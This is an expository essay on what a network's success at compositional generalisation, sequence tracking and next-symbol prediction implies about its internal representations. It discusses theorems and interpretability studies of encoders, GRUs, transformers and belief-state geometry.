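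Suppose there are k concepts with two values each, which makes 2^k combinations. A researcher keeps the encoder fixed, trains the readout on some combinations and tests it on all of them. The theorem allows two kinds of training set. The first contains just over half the combinations, chosen in any way. The second contains a single combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, the first kind contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 11.

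Uselis and colleagues set three conditions. Divisibility requires that for every combination there is some vector the readout would label with it. Transferability requires that the readout label every combination correctly, whichever allowed training set it was trained on. Stability requires that readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for the same picture.

Transferability implies divisibility, and transferability is what most people would mean by recognising new combinations. Uselis and colleagues' definition of compositional generalisation also requires stability, so their success premise is stronger than their paper's title suggests.

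### The theorem and its proof

Proposition 1 concerns linear readouts trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, with cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. If all three conditions hold, then each concept has two vectors, one for each of its values, such that:

1. The vector for any combination is the sum of the vectors for its k values.
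2. The difference between one concept's two vectors is orthogonal to the difference between any other concept's two vectors.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues. They showed that when a linear boundary can separate two classes, this kind of training turns the classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The scores keep growing during training, so the proof rescales them to make the nearest training points score exactly +1 and −1.

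Suppose the two concepts are colour and shape, and the training set consists of a red square, a blue square and a blue circle. A maximum-margin boundary has a nearest point on each side. The red square is the only red thing in the set, so it must be the nearest point on the red side, and it scores +1 for redness. In another training set, the red circle is the only red thing, so it also scores +1. By stability, the classifier is the same for both training sets. Every red thing therefore scores +1 and every blue thing −1, whatever its shape.

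A maximum-margin classifier's weights point along the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all the blends of its members. In the set with a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, this line runs from the red square to the blue square, or to some blend of the blue square and the blue circle. In the set with a red square, a red circle and a blue square, it runs to the blue square from the red square, or from some blend of the red square and the red circle. The colour classifier is the same in both cases, so the two lines have the same length and direction, and the score for squareness must change by the same amount along each. The score can't rise along the first line, because it starts at a square, and it can't fall along the second, because it ends at one. The score therefore stays the same along both lines, which rules out any blending, so both lines join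 the red square to the blue square.

The step from red to blue is therefore the same for squares as for circles. Starting from the blue circle, we can reach any other combination by adding the step for each concept that differs, so each combination's representation is the blue circle's plus a sum of steps. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shape step is orthogonal to the colour classifier's weights. Those weights point along the colour step, so the two steps are orthogonal.

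The same reasoning works for any number of binary concepts. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that this kind of training guarantees transfer and stability if the vectors are sums of orthogonal parts. In this setting, assuming stable transfer is therefore equivalent to assuming the geometry. The argument is still useful because a researcher can test stability by retraining a readout, without analysing the vectors themselves.

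The theorem requires less structure than a language of thought. If the colour of an object and the colour of the background are separate concepts, the vector for a red object may be unrelated to the vector for a red background. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this in a network with separate atoms for John-as-lover and John-as-beloved. Uselis and colleagues also say that a list of concepts doesn't capture which attributes belong to which objects or how objects relate in space. A list that contains only "cat" and "person" is the same whether the cat is on the person or the person is on the cat.

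### Transfer without the geometry

We can see how much depends on stability from a small example, which isn't in the paper. Give the pictures the following vectors:

- blue circle: (0, 0)
- red circle: (1, 0)
- blue square: (0, 1)
- red square: (1.2, 1.2)

With two concepts, both kinds of allowed training set contain three of the four combinations, so there are four possible sets. The table gives the maximum-margin rules for each set, where x is the first number in the vector and y is the second.

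| Left out of training | Rule for "red" | Rule for "square" | Label for the missing picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | x > 0.5 | y > 0.5 | red square |
| blue circle | 6x − y > 2.5 | 6y − x > 2.5 | blue circle |
| red circle | 6x + y > 4.7 | y > 0.5 | red circle |
| blue square | x > 0.5 | x + 6y > 4.7 | blue square |

Every readout labels the missing picture correctly, so transfer is perfect from every allowed training set. For the red circle at (1, 0), for instance, 6x + y is 6, more than 4.7, and y is 0, less than 0.5.

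But the vectors don't have the required geometry. The step from the blue circle to the red circle is (1, 0), and the step to the blue square is (0, 1), so the red square would have to be at (1, 1), but it isn't. Stability fails because the rule for "red" changes with the training set. A new picture at (0.6, 0.4) would count as red under three of the four readouts and as blue under the one trained without a red circle.

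The red square can have any value from about 0.71 to 1.36 in both coordinates, not just 1.2, without breaking transfer, but all the readouts agree only at 1. So the fact that these models label new combinations without a mistake doesn't show that their vectors are sums. The substitution objection applies again, because a weaker condition, that each vector falls on the correct side of every boundary, explains the transfer just as well.

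The example is limited because its vectors are still close to sums. With the red square at (1.2, 1.2), the best additive fit accounts for about 99% of the variation among the four vectors. A third dimension allows a larger departure from additivity. With the red square at (1, 1, 0.9) and the other three vectors in the plane, transfer is still perfect, and the best additive fit accounts for about 92%. Transfer from every small training set may always require something roughly additive, but Proposition 1 doesn't establish this.

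In their appendices, Uselis and colleagues also construct vectors that some linear readout labels perfectly even though sums fit them badly. Their measure of fit, for which 1 is perfect, ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. These examples show that a perfect readout exists, but not that training on a few combinations would find it. Uselis and colleagues defend stability as a way to exclude boundaries that pass arbitrarily close to the data, and they call it an idealisation. That seems fair for a design goal, but stability is awkward as part of a success premise, because no real model will give exactly the same probabilities after retraining.

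### How many dimensions the concepts need

The paper also has a result that doesn't use stability. If linear classifiers correctly label every combination of k concepts, the vectors must have at least k dimensions (d ≥ k, Proposition 2).

Suppose a model represents three binary concepts in a plane, with a line as the boundary for each concept. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but the concepts have eight combinations, so at least one combination has no region. In general, k flat boundaries in fewer than k dimensions make fewer than 2^k regions. The same bound applies to concepts with more than two values, because a model that can tell 68 animals apart can tell any two of them apart.

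This is about as good as a transcendental argument gets, because the success premise is clear, the necessity is mathematical, and the conclusion holds for any encoder and training method. The conclusion is modest, though, since the encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested produce vectors with 384 to 1,280 dimensions, and their main datasets have at most seven concepts. Stricter requirements on the readout give higher bounds. If every match must get one fixed score and every mismatch another, then k concepts with n values each need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For ten concepts with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10.

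The bound d ≥ k applies only when every combination has to be readable, including the one in which all the concepts are present at once. Researchers who think that language models hold more features than dimensions usually assume that only a few are active at any moment. The bound therefore does not conflict with *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which reports that the number of features a network can store and read out linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

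### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing encoders match the geometry. They tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP both learn from captioned pictures but use different losses, while DINO learns from pictures alone. The main datasets were dSprites (simple shapes that vary in six ways), MPI3D (objects that vary in seven ways) and PUG-Animal (computer-generated animals, with 68 characters, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures).

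To find the vector for "red", they subtracted the overall average from the encoder's vectors and then averaged the results over all the red pictures. They added up the vectors for each picture's concepts and compared the sum with the encoder's output for that picture. In dSprites this means rebuilding 180,000 vectors from 49 concept vectors. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the encoder's output that the sums account for.

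As precautions, they discarded any part of the vectors that their concept classifiers didn't use and rescaled the rest so that it varied equally in every direction. Without the rescaling, a few dominant directions can make a poor fit look good. In one constructed case, vectors with no information about one of their two concepts had an R² of 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

The trained encoders had R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, so the sums account for roughly half of the variation that the classifiers can use. A random baseline had values of 0.12 to 0.42. Each model beat the baseline on each dataset, but by at most 0.18 where the baseline reached 0.42.

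The results for orthogonality were better. In the trained encoders, the average similarity between the directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means parallel. That is an angle of about 83 to 85 degrees. An untrained encoder averaged 0.32, or about 71 degrees. Random vectors with many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, and two with 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The trained encoders' directions were therefore much closer to orthogonal than the untrained encoder's, but not as close as random vectors would be.

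Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. In the main test, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The correlation held on all three datasets and persisted when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also appeared when the classifiers came from CLIP-style text encoders, on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun.

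This is what we'd expect if additive structure helps with new combinations, but there are other explanations. A better encoder might do better on both measures for some unrelated reason. Both measures also depend on the same classifiers, so badly trained classifiers could lower both. On dSprites and MPI3D, once accuracy was near its maximum, a better additive fit went with hardly any gain in accuracy.

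### Can a necessary condition hold halfway?

If the geometry is necessary for success as Uselis and colleagues define it, a model with an R² of 0.5 doesn't succeed in that sense, and Proposition 1 implies nothing further about it. What the model does achieve might depend on the additive half of the variation, or equally on something else. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the gap between current models and the predicted geometry may explain why these models fail on unusual combinations, and that larger models may converge on that geometry.

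One could test this with an encoder whose classifiers transfer almost perfectly from very small training sets. If its R² were close to 1, an approximate version of the theorem would look plausible. If it were near 0.5, transfer evidently wouldn't need the geometry. The correlation can't show whether transfer needs the geometry, because a property can be helpful without being necessary.

The claim that ordinary training tends towards this geometry has better support. In a simulation without pictures, Uselis and colleagues assigned each combination a random vector, then trained the vectors and the classifiers together with standard losses. In most settings R² reached at least 0.7, and the concepts became more nearly orthogonal as their number grew. But they trained a vector for every combination, up to 100,000 of them, and measured the geometry of those same vectors. The result therefore shows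 how training affects the combinations it includes, but not what success on unseen combinations requires.

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's other limits. The proof covers only binary concepts, whereas the tests include concepts with dozens of values. The theorem requires stability across all the allowed training sets, including the least favourable, when stability on average might be more realistic. It also assumes a linear readout, because a sufficiently flexible readout could memorise an answer for every vector, and then almost any encoder would pass. If a network has non-linear layers before its final linear one, Uselis and colleagues count those layers as part of the encoder, so the conclusion applies only to the vectors that enter the final layer.

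The most important limit on an argument from success is that the encoder stays fixed. The combinations are new to the readout, but they may have appeared many times in the encoder's own training data. PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO partly address this, since both came out after the CLIP models and contain combinations that are unlikely to appear in captions. The theorem does not distinguish between an encoder that handles a new combination and one that was trained on it many times.

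### The linear representation hypothesis

Uselis and colleagues offer their theorem as a foundation for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in their activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks encode all their features this way, from a weak version, that they encode some this way. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing a model's activations along them changes its behaviour as expected. The survey adds that such evidence for one feature doesn't justify a conclusion about another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers.

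The theorem doesn't establish the strong version, because it covers only concepts that a linear readout can recognise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes the claim that a network represents its features linearly from the claim that something can read them out linearly. Uselis and colleagues assume that a linear readout works and derive the format from this assumption and stability, but a network might not need such a readout.

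Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks of this kind in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. GRUs are recurrent networks with adjustable gates that control how much of each new input to let in. The 30 possible symbols can form about 20 trillion sequences of length nine, and the networks trained on a million sequences. On new sequences, the smallest networks, with 48 numbers in their state, were right 95% of the time, and networks with at least 128 numbers were right almost every time.

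The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. To test this, they replaced the contents of the supposed subspace with those from another sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. They then noticed that the gates in the smallest networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, which suggested that these networks stored each symbol at its own scale.

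We could store the digits 3, 5 and 2 in much the same way, as the single number 3.52. To change the middle digit from 5 to 8, we add 0.3. Multiplying such a number by a fixed constant doesn't generally give its middle digit, but we can recover all the digits by removing them one at a time. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, and tested it by adding the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each intervention had the predicted effect.

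| Size of the state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Real networks illustrate the uniqueness objection. The same architecture, trained on the same task, learns different formats depending on its size, and all of these networks succeed on new combinations. The largest networks respond as predicted to both the linear and the onion interventions, so even a successful intervention doesn't always single out one description.

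Csordás and colleagues rightly present the onion as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. It affects the two halves of Proposition 1 differently. If adding a scaled vector is enough to change a symbol, the state is still roughly a sum with one term per position. But the terms for different positions lie along the same directions, so they are far from orthogonal and no linear readout can separate them. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a GRU doesn't read its memory linearly. It produces one symbol at a time and updates its state as it goes. A researcher with only the theorem and the network's near-perfect score might well have predicted orthogonal memories, and would have been wrong about the small networks.

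### Days of the week

Another challenge is that a single concept may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for multidimensional features that cannot be split into independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a location, or into parts that never occur together. They found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to answer questions that require counting forward in days or months.

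A circle needs two dimensions, so these features refute the idea that every concept is a single line. They don't conflict with the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, which restricts how different concepts relate but not what shape the values of one concept form. For example, the seven terms for "day" in a sum can be seven vectors on a circle. In Uselis and colleagues' own data, the vectors for an object's orientation in dSprites traced a smooth curve in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

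It is less clear that the weekdays form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases about early and late times of day shifted a weekday's position towards the neighbouring day, as if the model placed time continuously around the ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. When they moved an early layer's activations around the ring at a constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days.

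Clock times shifted the activations along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activations partway to the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted in sentences about trains, but moving them the same distance in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to encode the time of day mostly in directions nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

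Gupta and colleagues also looked at natural text, where different contexts moved all seven days together without rotating them around the ring, much as we'd expect if the vector were the sum of a day and a context. This fits the view of Uselis and colleagues better than a continuous ring would have, but none of it comes from an argument about success. To work out which day comes two days after Monday, a model has to distinguish the seven days and use their order, which it could do whether or not anything lies between them.

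## From tracking a sequence to internal states

When a device reads a sequence one symbol at a time, we can prove that it must distinguish certain cases, as a model must distinguish the days of the week, and we can count those cases. The basic result is a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

Suppose a device reads strings of the letters a and b, and at any point must output whether the string so far belongs to a certain set. Two strings are distinguishable if some continuation puts one of them in the set and leaves the other out. Adding nothing counts as a continuation, so a string in the set is always distinguishable from one outside it. Two strings belong to the same class if they are not distinguishable. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a device with finitely many states can give the correct output for every string if and only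 if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such device has exactly one state per class.

A short proof shows that the device needs at least that many states. If two strings leave it in the same state, it will give the same answers after both, whatever letters follow, because it reads each letter once and keeps only its state. But if the strings are distinguishable, some continuation requires different answers, so the device will get one of them wrong. A device that never makes a mistake must therefore be in different states after any two distinguishable strings, so it has at least as many states as there are classes.

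A device that recognizes the set of strings in which the number of a's is divisible by 3 needs at least three states, because the empty string, "a" and "aa" are all distinguishable from one another. The empty string is in the set, because zero is divisible by 3, while "a" and "aa" are not. Adding an a to each of those two gives "aa", which is still outside the set, and "aaa", which is in it. Three states are enough, because the device can ignore the b's and keep track of the remainder when the number of a's is divided by 3.

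The "must" in this argument is logical, and the conclusion is stronger than the one we could draw about carrying in addition. The state has to contain the remainder, and the device has to use it. If we put a device that has just read "a" into the state it would have been in after "aa", its answer after the next "a" has to change. But as with the carry, the argument doesn't determine how the state encodes the remainder. A larger device could keep the remainder on division by 12, with four states for each remainder on division by 3.

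The success premise can cover just a few strings. A device that answers correctly for the empty string, "a", "aa" and "aaa" has at least three states, because the proof used no other strings. But those four answers don't show that it tracks the remainder on longer strings, since it might accept every string with three or more a's. Researchers who use the theorem to test world models therefore need many more strings and continuations.

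### How a transformer avoids keeping a state

The argument depends on the premise that the device reads the string once and keeps only its state. Someone with the whole string on paper can count the a's at the end without having kept track of anything along the way.

A recurrent network satisfies the premise, since it carries only its state from one symbol to the next. A transformer doesn't, because in every layer each position can draw on the activations at all earlier positions, so the network can work out the answer from the whole string at once. If we defined its state as everything it keeps, including those earlier activations, the theorem would apply, but we would learn nothing from it, because a complete record of the input obviously differs whenever the input does. The short explanation in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) for why transformers do so well despite their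 limits is that they can often turn state tracking into retrieval from the input.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out how much this can save. An automaton is a device of the kind in the theorem, and the transformer's task is to give the automaton's state after every symbol in a sequence of length T. A transformer with T layers could imitate a recurrent network by computing one step per layer. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. They prove that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T and whose layers don't have to be very wide.

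The network in the proof combines the steps before computing any states. In our example, the letter a means "add 1" and b means "add 0". A layer can combine neighbouring letters without the current remainder, so that "ab" becomes "add 1" and "aa" becomes "add 2". The next layer combines pairs of pairs. Each round doubles the length covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 letters. Until the last rounds, the activations late in the string represent how a stretch of letters would change any starting remainder, rather than the current remainder itself.

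For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow. One layer can determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even by adding up the 1s from all positions at once and then checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to prove that a fixed depth is enough for every solvable automaton, meaning one that can be built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset.

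The standard example of a task that isn't solvable is keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth can do this for inputs of every length, given limits on its width and numerical precision, unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. The standard conjecture is that they differ. This is also a transcendental argument, from success at every length to a depth that grows with length. But it depends on that unproved conjecture, and no finite test can establish that a model succeeds at every length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) also warns that the limit doesn't explain why a model makes errors on the finite inputs in a test.

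Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, including two that aren't solvable, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. A 16-layer network can't take 100 steps at one step per layer, so these scores are evidence that training finds shortcuts.

Unfamiliar inputs showed the difference between a shortcut and a running state. In the odd-or-even task, half of the symbols in training were 1s on average. When Liu and colleagues changed that proportion, accuracy fell, mostly on totals that were rare in training. We'd expect this from a network that counts the 1s and has learned separately which totals are odd. A million random sequences of 100 symbols probably won't include any with 75 or more 1s, so training gives the network little chance to learn whether such totals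 are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in either test. Transformers matched it when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the intermediate states and gave them a bias towards recent positions, which leads them to a step-by-step solution. So the inference from success to a running state works for some networks, but only if the success extends to unfamiliar totals and lengths.

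### Two mechanisms for one task

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside language models that had learned to track rearrangements. They trained the models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order.

They considered four methods a transformer might use. It could apply the rearrangements one at a time, find the answer in a fixed number of layers, or combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' proof. The fourth method begins with parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or an even number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders. An even number of swaps can lead to only three of them and an odd number to the other three, so knowing the parity halves the candidates. The model then identifies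 the correct order among those left by combining rearrangements in pairs.

Li and colleagues predicted what each method should look like in two tests. In the first, they trained probes to read the current order, and its parity, from each layer. The number of positions at which a probe can read the order should grow by a fixed amount with each layer if the model works one step at a time, and double with each layer if it combines rearrangements in pairs. In the second, they intervened by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence, restoring the original activations up to some position in one layer, and checking whether the original answer came back.

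Some models fitted the method of combining in pairs, others fitted the method that begins with parity, and none fitted the remaining two. Which method a model learned could depend on the order of its training examples alone. In the parity models trained on three objects, the six orders formed a triangular prism in the activations, with one direction for parity and a plane at right angles to it for the remaining three-way choice. In the other models, probes could read parity only from the last layer or not at all.

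Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, so their scores at those lengths couldn't show which method they used. On longer sequences, the models that combined in pairs generally did better. The orders predicted by the parity models still had the right parity at lengths where the orders themselves were already wrong. That pattern of errors would be odd unless a model computed parity separately.

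This is the uniqueness objection again, and here the alternatives are found in two trained networks of the same design. Still, the method a model learns is partly predictable. Pythia models tended to combine in pairs if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and to begin with parity if they hadn't. GPT-2 models were about evenly split in both cases. Li and colleagues could push models towards the parity method by first training them to predict parity alone.

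Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may show the pattern expected of a method without using that method, so inferring the method from the pattern would be affirming the consequent. A mismatch rules out the method, or at least the version they described. Their evidence that the models don't go step by step is therefore stronger than their evidence for what the models do instead.

For ordinary language models, even the success premise is doubtful. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each variable gets a value that never changes. At the third, a variable's new value can depend on its old one, as when a program adds 1 to a count. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, solved the third level robustly. An argument from success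 at tracking states over long inputs therefore lacks its premise for these models unless it restricts the inputs considerably.

### Causal states

In all these tasks, the input determines the state, but often it doesn't. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that one reason tracking states in code is difficult is that a reader can't always observe every action. A system that predicts what comes next usually has the same difficulty, because it has access to the symbols but not to the process that produces them.

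Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group the possible pasts of a process much as Myhill and Nerode grouped strings. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow. They prove that someone who knows only the causal state can predict as well as someone who knows the entire past, and that every other grouping that predicts as well uses more information. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that any such grouping only splits the causal states further, apart from exceptions whose total probability is zero. Researchers in several fields found this idea independently. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces versions of it in reinforcement learning back to 1965.

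For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. We see the tosses but don't know which coin it is. The fair coin gives two heads in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the biased coin with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After two heads, the probability that we're watching the biased coin is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or 0.764. The probability of another head is 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5, which is about 0.81.

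After one head and one tail, in either order, the two figures are 0.25 and 0.09. The probability of the biased coin is then 0.265, and the probability of a head on the next toss is about 0.61. An ideal predictor must therefore distinguish HH from HT, but it doesn't have to distinguish HT from TH, because the order of past tosses doesn't affect the probabilities of later ones.

No trained network is an ideal predictor, but near-ideal success is enough in this case. A predictor's surprise at an outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that outcome. If a predictor gives heads the same probability after HH as after HT, the best probability it can give is 0.757, the overall frequency of heads in those cases, and its surprise then averages 0.80 bits. An ideal predictor averages 0.77 bits. A predictor that averages 0.78 bits must therefore give heads different probabilities after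 HH and HT.

After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 causal states, one for each possible number of heads. The number of causal states keeps growing with more tosses, because no two combinations of heads and tails give exactly the same probability that the coin is biased. A device with finitely many states therefore cannot predict this process perfectly, even though it involves only two coins. A device that stores a single number with unlimited precision can, because it needs only the probability that the coin is biased.

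A belief state is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible hidden states, given what has happened so far. The term doesn't imply that the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Shalizi and Crutchfield's results support the claim that if a recurrent network predicts as well as possible, its state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes the implication for transformers as "much less obvious" and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

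The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. The main one, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 90% and moves to each of the other states with probability 5%. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 85%, and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

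An ideal predictor starts by giving each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If B comes next, the predictor allows for the chance that the state has changed and then updates on the new letter, which gives 36%, 59% and 5%. The sequence BA would give 59%, 36% and 5%, so order matters, unlike with the coins. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

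Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per position to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear probe that maps the final layer's activations to the ideal belief state for the same input, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and plotted its outputs for the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the outputs fell near the centre of the triangle, so a linear probe can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

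Mess3 is an easy case for the hypothesis, although the fractal is impressive. The probability that the next letter is A rises in a straight line, from 11% to 77%, as the probability of the first state goes from 0 to 1. The same is true of the other letters and states. Anyone who knows the correct probabilities for the next letter can therefore work out the belief state, and a network trained to predict the next letter needs those probabilities anyway.

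In Shai and colleagues' second process, predicting the next bit can take less information than predicting later ones. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once a predictor knows where the groups of three begin, its prediction for the second bit is the same whether the first was 0 or 1, because the second is random. A recurrent network still has to keep the first bit to predict the third, but a transformer can go back and read it again.

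The trained transformer represented such distinctions anyway. The distances between belief states read from its activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95. Distances between next-bit probabilities explained the distances read from the activations much less well, with an R² of 0.31. However, the probe recovered the belief states only when it used the activations of all the layers together.

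Rick Goldstein, a participant in a research hackathon, then showed that a transformer can predict this second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. He chose its weights by hand. Shai and colleagues present their result as a finding about what training tends to produce, so his network doesn't contradict it.

Their experiments also leave open whether the network uses the belief states, since they read the activations without changing them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did change activations in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They studied six open language models that had not been trained specifically on hidden Markov processes. Each model read a 20,000-letter sequence from each of 40 such processes, most of them newly designed, and picked up the pattern as it read. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters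 and then levelled off.

Balcells and colleagues point out that these predictions alone don't show that the models have belief states, because a model might look only at the last few letters. They therefore calculated how well one could predict with a memory of exactly k letters. For the four processes they use as their main examples, the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as one could with a memory of 4 to 11 letters, so a short memory could explain its success without belief states.

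The activations held more information than the predictions would suggest. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Balcells and colleagues then altered the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, while comparable interventions without that substitution left them about as good as before. This is evidence that the models use the information.

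### The smallest model depends on which models we allow

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem identifies the fewest distinctions a perfect predictor can make. It doesn't determine how much memory a network needs, because the same set of distinctions can be large or small depending on how we describe it. For example, predicting the two coins requires infinitely many causal states, but a single number can specify the current one.

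In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on processes for which this choice matters a great deal. One of them, the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols, 0 to 3. A quantum system with a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can.

Despite the word "quantum", an ordinary computer can do this with two numbers and a little arithmetic. The numbers are the coordinates of a point (x, z) in a disc, which represents the relevant state of the qubit. With the settings Riechers and colleagues used, the probability of symbol 0 is ¼(1 + 0.27z) and that of symbol 1 is ¼(1 − 0.27z), and x determines the probabilities of symbols 2 and 3 in the same way. At the centre of the disc, each symbol has a probability of 25%. If a 0 appears, the point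 moves to (0, 0.27), which raises the probability of another 0 to about 27%. If a 2 then appears, the point moves to about (0.27, −0.26), and 1 becomes more likely than 0.

A hidden Markov model with finitely many states can't do this because its possible beliefs form a shape with finitely many corners. With three hidden states, every belief is a mixture of three certainties, which is why the beliefs for Mess3 lie in a triangle. Adding states adds corners. A qubit has a continuous range of states of certainty, which form the rim of the disc. Riechers and colleagues also used a process called Moon, which no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum system can generate. A more general kind of linear model, which only has to give valid probabilities for the sequences, can generate Moon with three numbers.

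The smallest model of each process therefore depends on the class we choose from:

| Process | Hidden Markov model | Quantum model | General linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 2 states | finite | 2 numbers |
| Mess3 | 3 states | finite | 3 numbers |
| Bloch Walk | infinitely many states | one qubit | 3 numbers |
| Moon | infinitely many states | none that is finite | 3 numbers |

In the last column, one number is fixed by the others because probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough for the Bloch Walk and one is enough for the coins.

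The networks' activations matched the smallest general linear model in every case Riechers and colleagues tested. They trained transformers and several types of recurrent network on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and Moon, fitted linear probes as before, and compared the angles between belief states in the activations with the true angles. For transformers and LSTMs, the R² was at least 0.99. For comparison, they used the beliefs of a classical model that keeps only the last three symbols, and its R² was between 0.36 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and Moon. Untrained networks gave poor fits.

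Riechers and colleagues say that their networks are classical rather than quantum, and that activations act like real numbers only up to the precision of the machine. A network on a digital computer has finitely many states, so it only approximates the Bloch Walk, and a hidden Markov model with enough states could approximate it too. The proof that no finite classical model is enough applies only to perfect prediction, which no network achieves. Their best evidence for the disc is that the activations fit it well, and that evidence doesn't depend on the proof.

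Even the model in the last column is the smallest only if everything has to be linear. We could store both coordinates of the disc in a single number by alternating their digits, much as the small networks of Csordás and colleagues packed a sequence into overlapping directions. The activations would then have one relevant dimension instead of two, and a linear probe would not find a disc.

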